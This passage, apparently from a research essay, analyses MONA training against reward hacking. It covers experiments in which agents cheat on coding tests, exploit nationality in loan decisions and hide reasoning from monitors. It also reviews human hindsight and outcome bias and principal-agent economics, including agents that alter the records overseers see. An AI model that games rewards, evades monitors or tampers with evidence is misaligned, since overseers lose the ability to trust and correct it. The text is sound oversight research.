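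Longer training might teach the agent the task, or it might bring the hacking back. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, so it provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The code is public, which makes the question easy to study. Heath left approval computed from rollouts to future work. Testing it would show whether the frozen-model result carries over to the grid world.

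### Are the tasks too artificial?

Lindner told Filan that a big criticism of the experiments is that nobody would try to build a better coding agent this way. The team had begun with more complicated programming tasks and settings with several agents. Training language models over many turns was difficult then, and the agents rarely tried anything sensible enough for training to improve. By the June 2025 interview, he expected such training to be much easier, and he most wanted to see a realistic demonstration as follow-up work.

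One abandoned task shows that ordinary training doesn't always find the hack. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each knew the most it should pay for each item. Farquhar and colleagues expected agents trained on the whole series to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA agents, which learn from one auction at a time, to bid up to their limits. The agents trained on the whole series tried several ways of colluding, which raised their rewards. But they always drifted back to bidding up to their limits, which is how the MONA agents bid. The researchers blame the long episodes and having two agents learn at once, and call the result inconclusive.

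The setup of the main experiments also encouraged hacking. The prompt asked for bad code, the loan data made nationality a perfect predictor, and the camera stood where a box could block it. These choices make hacking more likely than it would be in an average task, so the experiments can't show how often real training would produce it. They are still useful for testing the effect of changing one feature of the training while keeping the rest the same, as in the comparison between a language model's judgement and a frozen model's decision. Realism matters less for that comparison than for a claim that developers should adopt MONA.

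### The cost in performance and the advice to wait

MONA should, almost by definition, score lower than ordinary reinforcement learning on the task's measured reward, because it doesn't optimize the total reward. In the programming and loan tasks, the extra reward from ordinary reinforcement learning came from cheating, so giving it up was an improvement. In the loan task, the whole gap between 0.4 and a perfect score comes from nationality.

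Those tasks were designed to have flawed rewards. When the reward is exactly right, as it is for winning in Go, the restriction can only hurt performance, and it might rule out strategies like AlphaGo's move 37. Farquhar and colleagues consider the method most valuable when evaluations of outcomes are imperfect and people don't trust their ability to judge the agent's steps.

Lindner replies that the overseer needn't be one person making a quick judgement. A team of experts could debate an unusual move and might approve it. He doesn't claim that MONA can match outcome-based training when the reward is well specified or the developer is lucky. He hopes it can produce systems significantly better than people that could, for example, automate AI safety research without many of the risks. He presents this as speculation, and the published experiments don't test it.

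The loan task also hides a possible drawback of MONA. Filan pointed out that nothing in MONA's training rewarded the agent for putting useful facts in the summary, since the monitor looked only for nationality. The agent did well anyway, probably because the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so it could repeat nearly everything. Lindner agreed that long applications and short summaries would probably lower its performance. He suggested having the rater also judge whether the summary contained the information relevant to the decision. This would still be a foresight rating, but the rater would need to know which information is relevant.

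For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring and detection before resorting to MONA. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. This works if they can recognize the behaviour, find a fix that doesn't break the agent, and replace the agent before it does serious harm. Farquhar and colleagues expected these conditions to hold for a while and then fail as agents grew more capable, so their advice depends more on the conditions than on the date.

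They make an exception for safety properties where even a few disguised failures would be intolerable and the monitor can't be trusted to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor teaches an agent to evade it, which they compare to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which selects for resistant bacteria. They also conclude that, in current training, developers who use a monitor's score as part of the reward shouldn't optimize over the whole task unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning.

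Developers rarely face this choice when training chatbots, because RLHF usually optimizes one response at a time and so, as Lindner put it, is "kind of MONA already". They face it when training agents on long tasks. His example was a research agent that might work for a day before anyone evaluates the final result. Under MONA, it might work for an hour before the overseer judged whether its approach was good. Lindner would make each step as long as possible without giving the model room to cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from.

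Step length also affects how much outcome information the overseer gets. An overseer who reviews an hour of work sees whatever that hour produced, including logs and files that the agent could have altered. Myopic training treats the whole hour as one action, so it does not prevent tampering within it. A longer step therefore gives the agent more opportunity to find better methods and more chances to alter the evidence before anyone looks.

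## Experiments on how knowing the outcome changes human judgement

The calculations with Hugh treat the outcome weight λ as a number he chooses, but people who learn how a decision turned out have less control over how much the outcome influences them. Psychologists distinguish two errors. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision better or worse because of how it turned out, even though the decider could not have known the outcome. If the roof leaks, Hugh shows hindsight bias when he decides that anyone could have seen it coming, and outcome bias when he accepts that the leak was a one-in-ten accident but marks Arthur down anyway.

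### Events that look predictable afterwards

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (a reprint of a 1975 paper), Fischhoff (2003) gave students in Israel short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war that the British began in 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each description came with four possible outcomes. Some students were not told which outcome had occurred. The others were split into four groups, each told that a different outcome had occurred, so three of the four groups were told something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

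Students who did not know who had won a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while students who believed the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across his events, and in all of them the reported outcome seemed more likely to students who had been told it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Knowing the result also changed which facts students thought were important. Those who believed the British had won thought it important that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won did not.

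Raising an estimate in this way isn't always a mistake. Fischhoff acknowledges that news of a Gurkha victory could teach a reader something about 19th-century colonialism, or show how much the extremes of heat and cold had mattered. His second experiment is therefore more telling. He gave 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known it. Another 94 students guessed the estimates of people who had not known the result, and those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not.

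People also misremember their own forecasts. In a related study, participants estimated the chances of events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had. So if Hugh wants to learn how good his forecasts are, he has to write them down in the autumn.

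FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the original experiment. Chen and colleagues reproduced the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants. The other two attempts failed, and Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the experiment has low replicability. But other studies have also found hindsight bias. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) lists earlier ones on surgeons judging operations, physicians judging a diagnosis and voters remembering their election predictions.

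### One decision with two endings

To isolate outcome bias, an experimenter must tell raters everything the decider knew. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) did this with 20 students and a set of medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him from working. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. The man recovers in one version of the case and dies in the other.

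The students rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision received an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed. Across all seven pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the outcome was good. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said they shouldn't, but their ratings showed the same bias.

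In medical cases, a rater may suspect that the physician knew more than the description said. A later experiment used gambles instead, and the instructions said that a fair roulette wheel decided every outcome. In one case, a man chooses between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300. Raters scored his choice from −30 to 30. When he took the gamble, the average score was 7.5 if it paid and −6.5 if it didn't. When he took the sure $200, the average was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So the raters also responded to the result of the option he turned down. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds a version of RLHF on the assumption that human raters compare behaviour with alternatives in roughly this way.

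Outcomes also affected whom people were willing to trust. In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mixture. In one condition, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then from the half-red one. When both draws won, 13 participants became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 less. Yet the losing classmate had reasoned better, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch and a red card is a reason to stay. An overseer deciding how much freedom to give an agent could make the same mistake and give more to one that was only lucky.

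*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 participants. Each participant saw only one ending, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer from memory, as many of the original students had done. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a death. Among the 44 participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the average rating was still 0.75 higher after a success.

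Most participants in the replication, however, thought that outcomes *should* count, and every group's average on this question was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Baron and Hershey's students mostly thought outcomes should not count. A developer who asks raters to judge only the decision may therefore be asking for something they disagree with, whether or not they can do it. The replication used a single scenario and every version gave the outcome, so it can't show whether the success raised the rating or the death lowered it.

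These gaps can be roughly converted into outcome weights. The rating scale is six points wide, so a difference of 1.1 points between the two endings is about 0.18 of its range, which gives λ ≈ 0.18. The same conversion gives about 0.05 for an experiment in which Baron and Hershey stressed that the physician had no part in the operation and no further information. These raters were supposed to have a λ of 0. Even a weight of 0.18 would help Hugh little in the three-action example, because the over-promising patch beats the honest repair until the weight reaches 0.29.

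### Expert reviewers and a flooded bakery

Expertise gives limited protection against the influence of knowing the outcome. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. The reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

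The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a permanent injury replaced a temporary one, and rose by 28 points when the change went the other way. Injury severity made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs. The descriptions of the care were identical, but a reviewer might reasonably take a permanent injury as a hint of a lapse that the file leaves out, which could justify part of the shift.

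Kamin and Rachlinski played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge and could keep an operator on duty all winter for $100,000 a year. The operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river and cause a flood, which would do about $1,000,000 of damage. The operator was therefore worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. One group heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, before any flood. Another heard the same six witnesses as jurors in a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told the jurors to use only what the city had known when it decided.

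Six of the 25 committee members (24%) voted in advance to hire the operator, while most thought the precaution wasn't worth its cost. After the fact, 15 of the 26 jurors (57.7%) found the city negligent for not hiring one.

A trial also leads people to look for someone to blame, unlike a planning meeting, so hindsight may not explain the whole gap. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that the jurors also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood. But those estimates clustered around the 10% threshold, and Kamin and Rachlinski concede that some participants may have reached a verdict first and then picked a number to fit. Outcome bias could also have contributed. The law review article *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes believing that an accident was foreseeable from assuming that whoever caused it was careless, and either would produce more verdicts against the city.

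Whatever the mixture, a city that expects jurors like these will spend more on precautions than it would judge worthwhile in advance. An agent whose overseer reviews only accidents has the same reason to be overcautious.

### Effort in plain view

In those experiments the raters read about strangers and lost nothing themselves. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding outcome bias*, ran an experiment in which one participant, the agent, made an effort on behalf of another, the principal, who could then punish the agent. The principal saw exactly how much effort the agent had made, so the result added no information about it. Luck still biased the principals' judgements, which weakened the incentive to make an effort because part of the punishment depended on something the agent could not control.

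Brownback and Kuhn tried to reduce the bias by letting principals control what they learned about luck, but the principals did not avoid the information that biased them. Using independent third parties did not solve the problem either. Agents who controlled the information used the principals' bias to reduce their own punishment. Brownback (2025), in *Outcome bias*, has registered a follow-up that varies how the experimenter presents luck and measures whether a result in one task changes what the principal thinks of the agent in other areas.

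### How much one outcome can tell

Overseers of AI systems rarely know everything the agent knew, so they can legitimately take outcomes into account. Baron and Hershey point out that a result can be evidence about information only the decider had. They say judging by results is most useful when deciders have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. The shoppers who lowered their ratings in the study by Liang and colleagues weren't showing outcome bias, because the chatbot had information that they lacked.

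But one outcome is usually weak evidence. Suppose a good decision succeeds 80% of the time and a bad one 60%, and Hugh thinks Arthur is equally likely to have made either. A success should raise Hugh's confidence that the decision was good from 50% to about 57% (0.8/(0.8 + 0.6)), and a failure should lower it to about 33% (0.2/(0.2 + 0.4)).

Now suppose Hugh sees one outcome of each decision and ranks them by result. He ranks the bad decision higher if it succeeds and the good one fails, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. He ranks them correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. In the remaining 56% of cases, both succeed or both fail, and he has to guess. If he tosses a coin, he is wrong with probability 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.40, only a little better than the 0.50 he would get by guessing every time.

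Averaging helps. If Hugh sees $n$ independent outcomes of each decision, his chance of ranking them wrongly is approximately

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.2\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{0.8\times0.2+0.6\times0.4}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The numerator grows with the gap between the success rates, and the denominator measures the luck.

| Outcomes seen of each decision | Chance of a wrong ranking |
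|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 25 | 6% |
| 50 | 1% |

The number of cases needed rises steeply as the decisions' success rates get closer. Reducing the error to 5% takes about 27 outcomes of each decision here, but about 380 if the bad decision succeeds 75% of the time.

For a system in training, luck mostly adds noise that takes more ratings to average out, because training responds to average ratings. Outcome bias is therefore more unfair to a surgeon whose colleagues judge her on one death than to an agent whose developer averages thousands of ratings. Averaging fails if the overseer sees only the disasters, as the jurors in the flood case did, because the sample then leaves out the winters without a flood.

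Averaging also doesn't correct for altered records. Suppose an agent that makes the bad decision disguises three quarters of its failures as successes. Its recorded success rate is 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.9, above the good decision's honestly recorded 0.8. After seeing one outcome of each decision, Hugh ranks the two wrongly slightly more often than not. After seeing fifty of each, he ranks them wrongly about 92% of the time.

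### Answering for the process or for the result

Related experiments examine how people decide when they expect to be judged. In a 1996 paper, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared process accountability, where people must answer for how they reached a decision, with outcome accountability, where they answer only for how it turned out. They found that process accountability could improve people's judgements, while outcome accountability only harmed them. One plausible reason is that people who answer only for results are under pressure but get no guidance about what to do differently.

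In 2017, Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a forecasting tournament in which they randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability and followed them for ten months. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time. But those held accountable for their methods shared knowledge that helped other people more. Combining the two kinds of accountability kept part of each advantage.

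Several features of the tournament suit outcome accountability. Forecasters answered many questions, so luck could average out, and they could learn from their scores. The best method wasn't known in advance, so rules about process could hold a good forecaster back. Forecasters also can't easily change the event or the record of it, since someone predicting an election has nothing like Arthur's coating. The result is good evidence for hindsight ratings where all these conditions hold, but weak evidence for using them with agents that act on the things their overseers measure.

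### Warnings, alternatives and withheld outcomes

Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group the trial with extra instructions. The judge reminded these jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The defence lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had happened. Fourteen of the 25 (56%) held the city responsible, almost the same share as without the instructions.

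This fits the earlier work that Kamin and Rachlinski review. Warning people about hindsight bias, urging them to try harder and rewarding unbiased answers had all failed. Having people state reasons why other outcomes might have occurred reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The jurors only had to think about alternatives, and some may not have done so. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to the decider's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias.

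Withholding the outcome is the most reliable way to reduce the bias. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before learning its outcome. They think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but jurors would still know from the existence of a trial that something went wrong. The behaviour of Brownback and Kuhn's principals suggests that someone other than the rater also has to do the withholding.

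Developers can withhold outcomes more easily than courts can. They can cut an agent's log at the moment of decision and give the rater only what came before. If reviews are random, like Hugh's, the rater can't infer the result from being asked for one. When developers want the outcome to count, they can collect the foresight rating first, record the outcome separately and combine the two with a chosen weight. That is safer than showing raters the outcome and asking them to discount it.

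### From vignettes to overseers

One scheme between foresight and hindsight is to re-examine repairs after a bad result. The earlier example of it relied on a reviewer who could ignore the stained ceiling. The experiments suggest that no reviewer can do this, but the honest repair can still be rated highest. In the example, it failed 30% of the time and had a rating of 0.7. If the reviewer lowers that rating by 0.18 whenever the repair fails, its average rating falls to about 0.65. A penalty of 0.31, which matches the fall in the anaesthetists' approval, lowers the average to about 0.61. Both averages are still above the coating's 0.5 and the patch's 0.34. A larger penalty, or another option rated closer to the honest repair, could change the ranking.

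The effect may be larger or smaller for a working overseer. Most of the results come from students who spent a few minutes on a written case and had no stake in the answer. An overseer who rates the same agent hundreds of times might learn to allow for luck, or might form a view of the agent after two early failures and keep it. The replication of the bypass case produced a larger gap than the original, possibly because each person saw only one ending. This suggests that the size of the effect depends on details that developers would also have to choose. None of these experiments tested AI systems as raters.

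The written cases also leave out the danger that most concerns Farquhar and colleagues, that an agent might alter what its judge sees. The physician, the anaesthetists and the city could not do this, so the cases measure how people respond to reports of results that the decider cannot control. Only Brownback and Kuhn gave some of their agents control over the information, and those agents used it to escape punishment.

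## Evidence from contracts that pay for inputs or for outputs

Employers also have to choose between judging actions and judging results, and economists have modelled the choice and tested it in the field. They call the person who wants work done the principal and the person who does it the agent, so Hugh is the principal and Arthur is the agent. Moral hazard arises when the agent's actions are a burden to him and the principal can't see them.

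An output-based contract pays for results, much as a hindsight rating rewards them. Strict liability law similarly makes people pay for harm they cause, however careful they were. An input-based contract pays for what the agent does, such as the hours he works or the guidelines he follows. It is closer to a foresight rating, because the principal decides in advance which actions are worth paying for and then checks only whether the agent took them.

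### The cost of luck

In the standard model, Arthur puts in effort $e$ and produces output $e+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is luck with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. Effort costs him $ce^2/2$. Hugh sees only the output and pays a fixed sum $s$ plus a share $b$ of it. Arthur dislikes uncertain pay, and his risk aversion $r$ measures how much. His pay, less the costs of effort and risk, is worth

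$$s+be-\frac{c}{2}e^2-\frac{r}{2}b^2\sigma^2$$

Arthur does best by choosing $e=b/c$, so a larger share makes him work harder. The fixed sum only moves money between the two men. Their joint surplus is the expected output minus both costs:

$$\frac{b}{c}-\frac{b^2}{2c}-\frac{r}{2}b^2\sigma^2$$

This is highest at

$$b=\frac{1}{1+rc\sigma^2}$$

Suppose $r=2$, $c=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.5$, which makes the best share 0.5.

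| Contract | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage ($b=0$) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of output ($b=0.5$) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| All of output ($b=1$) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Payment for observed effort | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If Hugh could observe effort, he would pay Arthur a fixed sum for an effort of 1, and luck would not affect Arthur's pay. Because he cannot, the pair lose half of the possible surplus. Paying only for results is no better here than paying a fixed wage, because the extra work is worth exactly the amount Arthur would need as compensation for the extra effort and risk.

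If Arthur doesn't mind risk, $r=0$ and the best share is 1. He then works as hard as he would if Hugh could see him, and the surplus is the full 0.5. Holmstrom (1979) assumes a risk-averse agent because there is no incentive problem to solve with a risk-neutral one. Harris and Raviv (1979) also found that a principal gains nothing by monitoring the actions of a risk-neutral agent.

### Every signal that carries news about effort

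Hugh may not see Arthur's effort, but he can often see signs of it. Under Holmstrom's informativeness principle, a contract should use every signal that carries information about effort, even a noisy one. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb state more exactly that a signal has positive value if and only if it affects the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under different levels of effort.

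Suppose that Hugh also inspects Arthur's work, and the inspection measures effort with an independent error of variance 0.25, half the variance of output. He does best to base Arthur's pay on a weighted average of the two measures, with two thirds of the weight on the inspection and one third on output, which is still useful although it is less precise. This average has a variance of about 0.17, so the inspection, though imperfect, raises the best share to 0.75 and the surplus to 0.375.

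A signal can also help when it contains no direct information about effort. A record of the winter's storms changes what Hugh should conclude from a leak, even though it doesn't show how hard Arthur worked. If half the variance in output came from weather that Hugh could look up and allow for, the surplus would rise from 0.25 to about 0.33.

The informativeness principle has influenced research on pay, insurance and regulation, and according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists believe it is the most robust result about moral hazard. It seems to support a rating that combines a judgement of the action with the action's result. But the calculation assumes that Arthur can change the signals only by working harder. The principle also has a limit when the agent must both work and announce honestly when he has finished a new project. In *Moral Hazard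 Severity and Contract Design*, Dye and Sridharan (2005) found that whether a variable belongs in this agent's contract depends on how severe the control problem is, as well as on whether the variable is informative.

### Tasks that nobody measures

Most jobs involve several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed that this can make a fixed wage the best contract.

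Suppose Arthur willingly works eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between the ceiling and the rafters. Hugh values the roof at the square root of the product of the hours Arthur spends on each. With four hours on each, the roof is worth 4. Hugh then offers a small bonus for clean ceilings. An hour on the ceiling now pays more than an hour on the rafters, so Arthur spends all his time on the ceiling. The roof is worth nothing to Hugh, even if the bonus leads Arthur to work ten hours.

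The bonus does harm only if time spent on the ceiling leaves Arthur less time for the rafters. The model can therefore explain why employers pay fixed wages even when, as Holmstrom and Milgrom put it, "good, objective output measures are available". They also suggest separating the tasks, so that one person does the measurable work under strong incentives and another does the rest for a wage.

The programming agents in the MONA experiments faced a similar choice. Nobody measured how much of the problem their test cases covered, and agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote tests that covered less of it, which made a high score easier to get.

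Prendergast (1999) reports, in a survey of incentives in firms, that workers move their effort from unpaid to paid tasks. Employers should therefore avoid explicit performance pay in complex jobs, and they commonly rely instead on a supervisor's judgement, which is also open to influence.

### Yes men

Workers whose pay depends on a supervisor's opinion have a reason to agree with the supervisor. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this follows from the employer's need to motivate them. The employer can't check a worker's report directly, so she compares it with her own impression.

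Suppose a leak is equally likely to come from the chimney or from a valley in the roof. Arthur's inspection finds the true source 80% of the time, and Hugh's impression from the ground is right 70% of the time. Hugh pays a bonus when Arthur's report matches his own impression. If Arthur doesn't know what Hugh thinks, he earns the bonus 62% of the time by inspecting the roof and reporting honestly (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) and 50% of the time by guessing, so he has a reason to do the inspection and report what he finds.

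If Hugh mentions that he suspects the chimney, Arthur can earn the bonus every time by agreeing, without climbing the ladder. The diagnosis is then right 70% of the time instead of 80%. Arthur also follows a hint over his own inspection if it reveals Hugh's opinion with more than 62% reliability.

In Prendergast's model, the employer may drop incentive pay to keep workers honest, but then they work less hard. These losses arise even if workers are risk-neutral, so they don't come only from the cost of making workers bear risk. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that optimally designed contracts can get both full effort and truthful reports. The conflict between effort and honesty is therefore avoidable, but an employer who simply rewards agreement will face it.

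Workers may also distort their advice when they need permission to act. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who knows more than the principal about several projects. The adviser shares the principal's preferences among the projects, but ignores the value the principal would get from rejecting them all. When that value is moderate, the adviser tends to recommend projects that look better to the principal, even if another would be better for both of them. Arthur might know that a new membrane is the best repair and still propose ordinary tiles, because Hugh would turn down the membrane and hire nobody. A foresight rating puts Arthur in much the same position.

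### An agent watched for its actions

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asks when a principal is worse off for having more information about an agent. He distinguishes between observing the consequences of an action and observing the action itself. In his model, the agent cares only about being thought able, and neither the agent nor the principal knows at the start whether the agent is able.

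His numerical example can be told as a story about a fund manager who must choose between shares in a start-up and shares in a bank. Each is equally likely to do better. Half of all managers are good. A good manager's hunch is always right when the start-up will do better, but only half the time when the bank will. A bad manager's hunch is right half the time in both cases.

If investors see only whether the manager picked the winner, he does best by following his hunch, which is right 5/8 of the time. A success raises the investors' confidence that he is good from 1/2 to 3/5, and a failure lowers it to 1/3.

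Now let the investors also see which share he bought, and suppose they expect him to follow his hunches. A manager whose hunch favours the bank has a two-thirds chance of being right. But if he buys the bank and the start-up wins, investors know that he is bad, because a good manager never misses the start-up. If the bank wins, their confidence stays at 1/2. Their average confidence after he buys the bank is

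$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0+\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

If he buys the start-up against his own hunch, the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{5}{9}$$

The manager buys the start-up, as any manager in his place would, so his choice no longer reveals anything about his hunch. Investors are worse off for looking at more evidence, because he picks the winner only half the time and they learn nothing about his ability.

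This conformity depends on how uneven a good manager's skill is. Prat shows that honest choices become possible again if a good manager also recognizes the bank's wins at least three quarters of the time. Hiding the outcome strengthens the incentive to conform. If investors saw only the choice, their confidence in the manager would be 3/5 after buying the start-up and 1/3 after buying the bank. The gain from ignoring a hunch for the bank would then be 0.27, compared with 0.22 when investors also see the outcome. Prat proves more generally that the more reliably a principal observes consequences, the more she can observe actions without causing conformity.

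Prat's result is compatible with Holmstrom's, in which more information never hurts, because the two assume different contracts. Holmstrom's principal fixes in advance how pay will depend on each signal, so she can give a harmful signal no weight. Prat's principal can't make such a contract. She forms an opinion from whatever she sees, and once the agent has acted she always gains by looking, so she would have to commit beforehand to not looking.

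Prat cites a 1992 comparison of American funds by Lakonishok and colleagues as field evidence. Professional investors who talk to managers about their strategies choose pension funds, while ordinary investors typically choose mutual funds by their yearly returns. The pension funds, whose investors watched more closely, did worse. That fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways, and Prat offers it only as a possible link.

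Pure foresight rating corresponds to the case in which the principal sees the action but not the result. In Christiano's chess example, Arthur shows this kind of conformity when he refuses to sacrifice his queen. He plays the move a capable player seems likely to play and ignores what he knows.

### Maternity care in Karnataka

In *Different Strokes for Different Folks?*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021) tested input and output contracts among private maternity-care providers in rural Karnataka, in southern India. J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, summarizes the design and main figures in *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*.

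The researchers randomly assigned 38 providers to input contracts, 53 to output contracts and 44 to a comparison group without incentives. Input contracts paid for care above a set baseline in five areas, from pregnancy to the care of newborns after birth. Output contracts paid for reducing heavy bleeding after birth, pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure) and sepsis, which are three major causes of maternal death. They also paid a bonus if none of a provider's newborn patients died. Each type of contract covered all the main inputs or outputs of maternity care, so that providers would not neglect unpaid tasks. All three groups received official guidelines on best practice.

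A provider could earn up to about 150,000 rupees ($2,700), slightly more than 15% of a specialist's salary. About a year later, the researchers surveyed the providers and 2,895 mothers.

| | Input contract | Output contract |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in heavy bleeding, in percentage points | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Fall relative to the comparison group | 23% | 20% |
| Average payment, in rupees | 13,850 | 56,812 |

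Neither contract changed the rates of sepsis, pre-eclampsia or newborn death. The two contracts reduced bleeding by almost the same amount, but the output contract cost about four times as much. J-PAL concludes that paying for inputs was more cost-effective. The cost also depended on the prices and baselines the researchers chose, so a different output contract might have cost less.

The health results were probably similar because both groups used more of the medicines that reduce bleeding. When the overseer already knows what works, as the guideline writers did, paying for actions works almost as well as paying for results. In theory, paying for results should help more when the agent knows something the guidelines omit.

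In the trial, bleeding under output contracts fell by 11 percentage points more among providers with advanced obstetric training than among less qualified ones, and the skilled providers seemed more likely to try new ways of delivering care. Input contracts worked equally well at all levels of skill. This is like the difference between MONA, which keeps an agent to strategies its overseer understands, and outcome-based training, which lets a capable agent go further. But the evidence is weak, since only 53 providers had output contracts, and the published article says more cautiously that those with advanced qualifications "may have performed better".

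The effect of output contracts also varied with providers' personalities. These contracts reduced bleeding by 13.3 percentage points among less conscientious providers and had no effect among more conscientious ones. They reduced it by 13 points among emotionally stable providers and had no effect among anxious ones. Anxious providers may not have responded because people who worry more get less from pay that depends on luck, but the trial did not measure that mechanism.

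Providers with output contracts appear to have concentrated on the outcomes they thought they could change. They generally believed that deaths after birth depended on care at home, and the bonus for avoiding them had no effect. An outcome incentive only works on an agent who believes his actions affect the outcome.

Another account of the project conflicts with these figures. *Improving maternal and child health programmes in India*, a summary from 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, reports that input contracts cut heavy bleeding by 28% and that output contracts had no such effect. Both accounts agree that paying for inputs worked, so that finding is more reliable than the exact comparison. The summary also reports that earlier evaluations overstated the benefits of a maternity programme in Gujarat because they did not account for which women chose to give birth in hospitals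 or for a general rise in hospital births. An accurate record can therefore also credit an action with benefits it didn't cause.

### Cameras and exam scores

In 2012, Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan reported an Indian experiment in which teachers' pay depended on how many days they came to work. Cameras with tamper-proof dates and times recorded their attendance. Absence fell by 21 percentage points compared with schools outside the scheme, and children's test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. The contract paid for one input, attendance, which teachers could not easily fake and which learning depended on.

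In a study published in 2010, Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer tested an output contract in Kenya that rewarded teachers for their pupils' exam scores. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the rewards but not on other exams. Teachers didn't come to school more often or set more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the tests. This raised the recorded scores but did little for the learning that the scores were supposed to measure. The researchers could see this because they also had results from exams that didn't affect the rewards.

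### How far the analogy holds

A trained system earns no wage and doesn't suffer when its reward is uncertain, so it needs no compensation for bearing risk. In the linear model, that means $r=0$, and the main economic argument for paying for inputs disappears. Luck still slows training, but this part of the theory, taken alone, supports pure hindsight.

The share $b$ has no direct counterpart in training either. It sets the strength of the incentive relative to the agent's cost of effort. If a system is trained on reward alone, halving every reward does not change which actions are best. The outcome weight $\lambda$ sets how much the result counts relative to a forecast. It is closer to the weights on output and inspection in the informativeness principle example. Those weights depended on how noisy each measure was, whereas the problem in the three-action example comes from errors that Arthur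 can cause.

Adding tampering to the linear model shows what happens to a risk-neutral agent who can cause such errors. Suppose Arthur can also spend effort $m$ on improving the record, at a cost of $km^2/2$, and Hugh pays him a share of the recorded output $e+m+\varepsilon$. Arthur now chooses $e=b/c$ and $m=b/k$. Only $e$ is worth anything to Hugh, and the best share becomes

$$b=\frac{1}{1+c/k}$$

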